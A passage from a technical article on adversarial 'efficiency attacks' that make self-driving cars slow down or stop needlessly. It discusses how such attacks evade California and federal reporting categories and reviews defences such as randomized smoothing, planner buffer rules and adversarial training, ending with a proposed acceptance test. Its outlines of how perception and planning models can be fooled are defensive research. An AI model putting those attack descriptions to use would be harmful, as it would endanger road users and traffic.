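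The attack was easier to detect in the image than in the driving. Sun and colleagues tested a filter that smooths image regions with unusually sharp changes in brightness. Even after smoothing, the brightness changes in the patch were 10.3 times as strong as those in the background. That would make the patch easy to find, but an ordinary advertisement on the back of a van might stand out in the same way.

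A diverted route is also easier to notice than lost speed, if someone compares the car's position with its planned route. "The car stays on its planned route" is a safety property, and the first wrong turn violates it at a definite time and place. For a slow car, the corresponding check is against the planned arrival time, but that is only a forecast, and a car could be four minutes late because of an attack or because a delivery van held it up.

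### What operators have to report

Regulators could in principle notice patterns that a single operator misses or prefers not to publicize. California's official figures now cover needless stops and hard braking, although critics sometimes claim that official figures ignore them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalized new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking events among the new data that companies have to report. Companies also have to report the miles they drive, so the public could compare rates as well as totals. Some provisions took effect at once and others follow in stages, as Autonomous Vehicle International reports, so useful figures will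 take time to build up. The state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis haven't changed.

The definitions decide what these figures will contain. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for vehicle testing defines an immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane on a public road after which a driverless car can't continue. Someone must retrieve the car, or a human at the scene or a remote driver must drive it. By that wording, several results of an efficiency attack don't count:

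- A car that drives slowly hasn't stopped.
- A car that stops for ten minutes and then drives on by itself was able to continue.
- A car that gives up a lane change and misses its exit is still moving.
- A car that moves again after advice from a remote assistant didn't need a driver. The rules define remote assistance separately from remote driving.

The last case could matter most. Operators have good reason to try solving problems by remote advice before sending a crew, so a fleet could have many needless stops but few immobilizations.

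The new category of system failures will catch little of this either. It covers malfunctions that keep the driving system from doing its job reliably, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies report them only when a test driver takes over as a result. In a successful efficiency attack, the software runs as designed, so a company could fairly argue that nothing malfunctioned. The category replaces the old disengagement reports, which covered every time autonomous mode was switched off, even as a precaution. The DMV dropped those reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. That criticism has merit, but the official record may no longer show when a test driver takes over because the car is too slow.

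California's rules also treat stopping as the safe response. A car that can't go on should reach a "minimal risk condition", which the rules define as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment requires permit applicants to describe how their cars come to a controlled stop after a failure and, as far as practicable, leave the travel lanes. The same rules give emergency workers a faster way to report a stuck car, because companies have had to certify since July 2026 that staff answer a dedicated telephone line within 30 seconds.

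NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. A car can count as involved without being hit if its braking contributes to a crash between other vehicles. The order doesn't require reports of needless stops that cause no crash. The agency learns of those through complaints and investigations, as it did with Tesla's phantom braking.

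| What happens | California DMV data | Federal crash report |
|---|---|---|
| Car cruises 7% slower | No category | No |
| Car brakes hard, nobody crashes | Hard braking | No |
| Car stops in a lane and later drives on | Not an immobilization | No |
| Car stops in a lane until staff fetch it | Immobilization | No |
| Car brakes hard and a vehicle hits it | Hard braking and collision | Yes, if the crash meets the criteria |

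Rules for automatic emergency braking address false activations before a car goes on sale. The US standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024, FMVSS 127, includes two tests for them. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more in either test. UN Regulation No. 152 requires manufacturers to design their systems to avoid braking when no collision is imminent, and lists situations for checking this.

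The parked-car test resembles the scenario in which boxes stopped Apollo and Autoware, but it covers only the emergency brake. A driverless car could pass it and still stop between the same two cars because its planner classifies the lane as too narrow. The 0.25 g limit also permits gentle braking, so a car that slowed from 80 to 40 km/h over ten seconds, at about 0.11 g, would stay well within it.

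## Reducing the weakness without making the car reckless

A car that is less likely to slow down for false snow, phantom vehicles and harmless boxes may also be less likely to slow down for real hazards. A defence can also prevent crashes without preventing needless slowness, as the one in the road-friction experiment does.

### A certificate that permits slowness

Yang and colleagues protected their classifier with randomized smoothing. The car makes many copies of each camera frame, adds different random noise to each copy, classifies them all and uses the most common label. A perturbation computed for one exact image has less effect on a vote among noisy copies. The vote also makes it possible to prove how large a perturbation the result can withstand. If label $a$ wins, it keeps its lead over a rival label $b$ against every perturbation shorter than

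$$\tau = \frac{v}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_a) - \Phi^{-1}(P_b)\right).$$

This is the certified radius. Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the noise, not a speed. $P_a$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $P_b$ is the probability that it gets the next most likely label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 0.84. A perturbation of length $d$ can shift any label's position by at most $d/v$. In the worst case, the winning label moves down by $d/v$ and the runner-up moves up by $d/v$, so the winner stays ahead as long as the original gap between them is greater than $2d/v$.

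What the certificate protects depends on which labels count as rivals. Yang and colleagues count only labels outside the safe set. Every other label is a rival for a snowy frame, but a sunny frame has no rivals because every weather label is safe for it. The safety guarantee on sunny frames therefore holds for perturbations of any size, including one that causes them all to be labeled snowy. The certificate is strictest on slippery roads and does not limit the loss of speed on dry ones, where an efficiency attack can slow the car the most.

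To protect against a slowdown, the label itself has to stay the same, so every other label must count as a rival. Suppose $v = 0.5$, and 80% of the noisy copies of a sunny frame come out as sunny and 12% as snow, with the rest split between the other labels. The radius is

$$\tau = 0.25 \times (0.84 + 1.17) \approx 0.50.$$

No perturbation smaller than 0.50 can change the label from "sunny". A false snow report would invalidate the controller's stability guarantee, but the guarantee remains valid if the label doesn't change.

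A designer could also choose a set between these two extremes. If driving at the light-rain speed on a dry road is acceptable, the permitted labels for a sunny frame would be "sunny" and "light rain". If 80% of copies are labelled sunny, 12% light rain and no more than 5% any other single label, the radius for staying within that set is about 0.62, compared with 0.50 for keeping the label unchanged.

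These radii are small in practice. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.50 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by about a third of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing a single pixel from black to white has a length of 1.73, so the certificate covers faint digital noise but not a sticker.

The car also has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. If 100 copies all agree, the 95% confidence bound shows only that the true probability is above 97%, which limits the radius to about 0.94 for $v = 0.5$. At 20 frames per second, using 100 copies per frame already takes 2,000 classifications per second.

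### What smoothing recovered

The published results are easy to misread because two column headings are swapped. The table for the stability attack labels its instability scores "velocity", and the table for the efficiency attack labels its speeds "instability". With the headings corrected, the smoothed classifiers had these results under attack:

| Noise $v$ | Carla speed | Carla instability | RTK speed | RTK instability | RobotCar speed | RobotCar instability |
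|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29.41 | 6.36 | 28.13 | 18.99 | 27.64 | 23.29 |
| 0.50 | 29.41 | 12.50 | 28.10 | 22.50 | 28.12 | 6.82 |
| 1.00 | 29.42 | 25.00 | 28.22 | 29.30 | 28.01 | 19.13 |

With the defense, the loss of speed fell from 7% to less than 0.1% on Carla, from 2% to about 1% on RTK, and from 11% to between 1% and 3% on RobotCar. Instability also fell on all three datasets, but not to zero.

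On Carla and RTK, the noise level that gave the highest speed under the efficiency attack also gave the worst instability under the stability attack. One likely reason is that strong noise makes the classifier mislabel more frames even without an attack. A certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, whether or not the label is right. If the classifier labels some slippery frames as dry, the average speed rises, which looks like an improvement in a test that measures only speed. Yang and colleagues don't report the smoothed classifiers' accuracy or speed without an attack, which would show whether this happened. They also don't say whether the attacker accounted for the smoothing when computing the perturbations.

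The stability table's rows and columns appear to be swapped. As printed, Carla's radius shrinks from 0.61 to 0.57 as the noise quadruples, although the formula implies that it should grow unless the vote becomes much closer. Swapping them back gives Carla radii of 0.61, 1.19 and 2.26, which match the efficiency table exactly. With this correction, the radii for staying in the safe set at the strongest noise are 2.26 for Carla, 1.99 for RTK and 2.06 for RobotCar. The radii for keeping the same label are 2.26, 1.84 and 1.92, so protecting speed as well as stability would shorten the radius by at most 8%. This presumably excludes the sunny frames, whose safety radius has no limit.

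### A guarantee that can stop the car

For the regression model, Yang and colleagues smooth by taking the median of the stiffness predictions for the noisy copies. A perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$ can move this median only between two percentiles of the original predictions:

$$\underline{p} = \Phi(-\epsilon/v), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi(\epsilon/v).$$

If $\epsilon$ equals $v$, the two percentiles are roughly the 16th and 84th. The controller receives the range between them, widened if needed to allow for the model's ordinary error $\beta$, and plans for every stiffness in that range. Because the range grows with $\epsilon$, the theorem guarantees stable control for perturbations of any size.

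This guarantee makes the car slower. Suppose the predictions for a dry road follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100,000 N/rad and a standard deviation of 10,000. Leaving out $\beta$, protection against $\epsilon = v$ gives a range of 90,000 to 110,000. At $\epsilon = 4v$ the range is 60,000 to 140,000, and at $\epsilon = 10v$ its lower end reaches zero, so the car has to stand still. Because the defence doesn't detect attacks, the car has to use the wider range on every frame, which slows it all the time, whereas an attacker would slow it only some of the time.

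The theorem computes the range from the clean image, but an attacked car has only the altered one. The car can use the altered image if it moves both percentiles outwards by the full $\beta$, which widens the range a little more. Estimating extreme percentiles also takes a lot of computation, because at $\epsilon = 4v$ the lower percentile cuts off only about one noisy copy in 32,000.

Under attack, the defended regression model had zero instability on all three datasets, compared with 200 without the defence. Its speeds under attack were 16.65 to 16.79 on Carla, 15.83 to 15.97 on RTK and 15.89 to 16.00 on RobotCar, all within about 1% of the undefended model's speeds when it wasn't under attack. Yang and colleagues don't state what perturbation size they built the ranges for.

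### Repairing the planner's rules

A planner that stops for cardboard boxes it has located correctly needs different rules, because smoothing can't help it. Nobody seems to have measured how the next three repairs affect both needless stops and crashes, so the numbers here only illustrate the trade-offs.

**Buffers that depend on speed.** Instead of the fixed buffer that Wan and colleagues found in Apollo, a planner could use one that shrinks when the car drives slowly, for example

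$$b(V) = 0.1 + 0.03\,V$$

with $b$ in metres and $V$ in metres per second. At 10 m/s this gives Apollo's 0.4 metres. In a lane 2.7 metres wide with a box at each edge, Apollo's default car has just under 0.3 metres to spare on each side, so it could pass at 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) instead of stopping for ever.

The crash risk comes from whatever the box hides. At 6.5 m/s, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs almost 6 metres to stop, so it would hit a child who steps out 4 metres ahead. Driving more slowly beside objects large enough to hide a person would reduce that risk. The buffer also has to exceed the error in the measured position of the box. If the buffer depends on the type of object, an attacker who can make the car mistake a pedestrian for a box can make it pass too close to the pedestrian.

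**Agreement between sensors before a stop.** If the car stops only when the camera and lidar both report an obstacle, a phantom in one of them no longer stops it. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 100 real obstacles and reports a phantom in 1 in 1,000 empty scenes, independently of the other. The two possible rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
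| Stop if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Stop only if both do | 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Requiring sensors to agree on an obstacle makes needless stops 2,000 times rarer but missed obstacles 200 times more common. It also makes it easier to cause a crash, because an attacker only has to hide an obstacle from one sensor.

A safer version would wait for agreement only when there is time. A car moving at 14 m/s towards an object 40 metres away must brake at about 2.5 m/s² to stop before it. If it first waits half a second for the other sensor, it must brake at 3.0 m/s², which is still moderate. With the object 15 metres away, the same wait raises the required braking from 6.5 to over 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The car should therefore brake at once for close objects, which are also the hardest for a lidar spoofer to fake. Agreement between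 sensors doesn't help with real boxes beside the lane.

A time limit on fallback stops can spare other traffic a lot of delay when a stop is needless. But simply driving on when the time runs out is dangerous if the sensors have lost sight of a person who is still there. The timer should instead start a sequence of more cautious steps. The car could first creep forward for a better view, then ask a remote assistant, then look for another route. At 1 m/s, with half a second to react and gentle braking at 3 m/s², it can stop within 0.7 metres. It should not even creep unless it can rule out that someone is touching it or lying under it.

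Testers should also check what resets the timer. An attacker could potentially restart it by making a phantom object repeatedly disappear and reappear. Wan and colleagues found a way around the timeouts Apollo already had.

### What the adversary gets rewarded for

Adversarial training alternates between training an opponent to make the driving policy fail and training the policy to withstand that opponent. The policy becomes robust mainly to the failures the opponent is rewarded for causing, and recent work usually rewards crashes.

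Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic. Their method, IGCARL, uses an adversary that alters the numbers describing the motion of the car and the six nearest vehicles. The adversary gets a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. They chose this reward because, they argue, an adversary that was also rewarded for making the car inefficient or uncomfortable might learn to cause those problems instead of collisions. This is a sensible way to look for crashes, but it gives the adversary no incentive to find efficiency attacks.

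Under the strongest attack, the car trained with IGCARL completed 87% of its turns, compared with 68% for the best competing method. Without an attack, it completed all its turns but drove at 12.57 m/s, 4.2% slower than the fastest competitor, SAC_Lag (13.12 m/s), a policy trained with safety constraints and no adversary. The paper's text gives the difference as 2.5%, which matches a comparison between IGCARL's speed under the strongest attack (12.79 m/s) and SAC_Lag's speed without one.

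Another row of the same results seems to show an accidental efficiency attack. Under a medium-strength attack, TD3, a standard policy without adversarial training, slowed by 37%, from 13.04 to 8.20 m/s. It completed 3% of its turns and crashed in 45% of them. In about half the runs it did neither, presumably because it ran out of time. The adversary received no reward for these unfinished runs.

A related method slowed the car more. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same left-turn task but let the adversary act in at most 5 of the 30 time steps, and again rewarded it only for safety-critical failures such as collisions. Under medium-strength attacks, the car trained this way completed about 96% of its turns, while an ordinary PPO policy completed 13%. Without an attack, both completed every turn, but the car trained this way drove at 10.98 m/s and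 the PPO car at 12.97 m/s.

The defence thus slows the car by 15% when nobody is attacking it, which is more than any of the efficiency attacks did in the road-friction experiment. Wei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off towards more cautious driving. The two systems are too different to compare directly, but a slowdown of this size matters, because a robotaxi company's cars would take about 18% longer to make turns in everyday service.

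Both methods might also help the policy resist slowdowns, because they penalize it when a perturbation changes its action, whether the change is extra braking or extra acceleration. But they train the policy only on perturbations chosen to cause crashes, so its resistance to slowdowns remains untested.

ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), uses a broader reward. The adversary controls another vehicle and is rewarded whenever the trained car's total reward falls, whether through a crash, discomfort or lack of progress. In each scene it generates 32 possible paths for the other vehicle, estimates how the car would do against each, and favours those that would lower the car's reward most. Some of the resulting scenes made the car stall at a junction without a collision.

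Cars trained against this adversary completed more of the route and crashed less often. Averaged over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, they completed 71.0% of the route, compared with 64.4% for cars trained on recorded traffic alone and 67.6% for cars trained against CAT, an adversary that picks paths likely to cause a collision. Their crash rate was 24%, compared with 32% with recorded traffic alone and 28% with CAT.

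These figures don't prove that the cars drove faster, because a crash can end the run early, so fewer crashes raise route completion even at the same speed. When the researchers used ADV-0 to retrain two trajectory planners, route completion rose by about 7.5% and crashes fell by roughly a quarter, but they note that the safer driving was somewhat less efficient. Some of the stalls may also have been justified, since the other vehicle was really there.

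| Method | What earns the adversary a reward | Result without an attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL | Collisions | 12.57 m/s, against 13.12 for SAC_Lag | Speed down 4.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | Safety-critical failures | 10.98 m/s, against 12.97 for PPO | Speed down 15% |
| ADV-0 | Any fall in the car's total reward | 74.2% of route, against 69.2% with recorded traffic | Route completion up 7% |

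To train a car against efficiency attacks, the adversary would need a reward for lost speed. One possibility is

$$r^{\text{adv}} = \frac{v_0 - v_1}{v_0} - \lambda c$$

where $v_0$ is the baseline speed, $v_1$ is the speed under attack, and $c$ is 1 if the car crashes. The weight $\lambda$ makes collisions unprofitable, so the adversary looks for slow but otherwise uneventful driving. A car that trained only against this adversary could learn to ignore every reason to slow down, so real hazards have to be part of the same training.

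### Models that brake too little

Some current driving models already fail in that direction. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images. It placed each object where the car would have reached it in half a second to two seconds, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes therefore comes from the object.

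To measure the reaction, they judged both plans in the edited scene and compared how often each was safe. All six models reacted too weakly. Even in the best result, with Alpamayo 1.5 and a standing pedestrian two seconds away, 62% of the plans were unsafe. AutoVLA hardly reacted in many scenes. In 35% of its pairs with a crossing pedestrian, the two plans differed by less than 5 centimetres on average.

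The two Alpamayo models usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop for a pedestrian, then planned a path with too little braking, so poor recognition doesn't explain most of the failures with pedestrians. Models like these might do well in a test for efficiency attacks, because a model that barely brakes for a real pedestrian may not brake for a phantom one either.

As one model, ReCogDrive, went through its three training stages, its NAVSIM benchmark score rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but the safety gain from seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 to 3.3 percentage points at low speeds. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that further training on ordinary driving can weaken reactions to rare hazards.

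The researchers then retrained ReCogDrive to brake. A third of the training scenes had an object inserted in the car's path, and the target plan stopped 1 metre before it where possible. Another third had the same objects beside the path and kept the original driving as the target, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for every inserted object. The rest were unedited. After only 276 training steps, the safety gain from seeing a hazard rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. The model also improved with animals, which weren't included in this training, and with real stationary vehicles.

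The retrained model lost little speed. Its progress score on ordinary scenes fell from 80.6 to 79.3, and it planned to cover at least 20% less distance than before in only 0.9% of unedited scenes. Even so, a model that plans twice a second would produce such a plan about once a minute if these scenes were typical. The experiment was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the car would slow down or whether the next plan would correct the error.

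Training with harmless objects beside the path is the most useful idea here for repairing an overcautious planner, because the model learns where an object has to be before it matters. A tester can check a repair with the same pairing of harmless objects and ones that matter.

### An acceptance test with two limits

A repaired system should have to meet limits on both collisions with obstacles ahead and lost speed, with the same software and settings in both tests. Otherwise, it could pass the collision tests by never moving or the speed tests by never braking.

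PlanFuzz's planning invariants are a good source of paired harmless and dangerous scenes, because breaking one of an invariant's conditions gives a scene in which the car may have to slow down or stop. For example, the harmless scene might show a pedestrian off the road and facing away from it, while in the dangerous one the same pedestrian turns around and walks into the lane. Other pairs could match a box just outside the lane with one in the middle of it, or a sunny frame altered to look snowy with a real snowy frame.

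The test has five steps:

1. Measure the speed of the unrepaired car in harmless scenes without an attack.
2. Repeat those runs with the repaired car.
3. Attack the repaired car in the same scenes, and compute the perturbations again for the new system. An old perturbation may fail only because the software has changed.
4. Run the dangerous twins without an attack. Use hazards that the car could avoid by braking at up to 8 m/s² on a dry road, with a lower limit on slippery ones.
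5. Run the dangerous twins again while an attacker tries to hide the hazard or make the road seem less slippery.

The limits below are suggestions, and a company should fix its own before it sees any results:

| Scenes | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no attack | Speed lost compared with the unrepaired car | 3% |
| Harmless, efficiency attack | Speed lost compared with the repaired car's baseline | 10% |
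| Harmless, efficiency attack | Needless stops and failed trips | None in 300 runs |
| Avoidable hazard, no attack | Collisions or loss of control | None in 3,000 runs |
| Avoidable hazard, crash attack | Collisions or loss of control | None in 3,000 runs |

With no failures in 300 independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate in such scenes is below 1%. With none in 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.1%. The limit is stricter for hazards because a crash does more harm. A car must pass in a simulator before further testing, but passing is not evidence that it is ready for public roads.

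The first limit rules out defences that work by making the car slow all the time. The policy that Wei and colleagues trained would fail it, with a loss of 15%. The retrained ReCogDrive model might meet the limits on lost speed, but it falls far short of those on hazards, since only 54% of its plans were safe in the scenes with real stationary vehicles.

Testers should repeat the procedure at several settings, such as different noise levels or buffer sizes, and plot the two errors against each other. If no setting meets both limits, the system needs better information, because adjusting a threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other. A thermometer is a cheap way to get better information, but an attacker could still make a dry road look snowy at −5 °C, so the harmless scenes should include cold, dry days.
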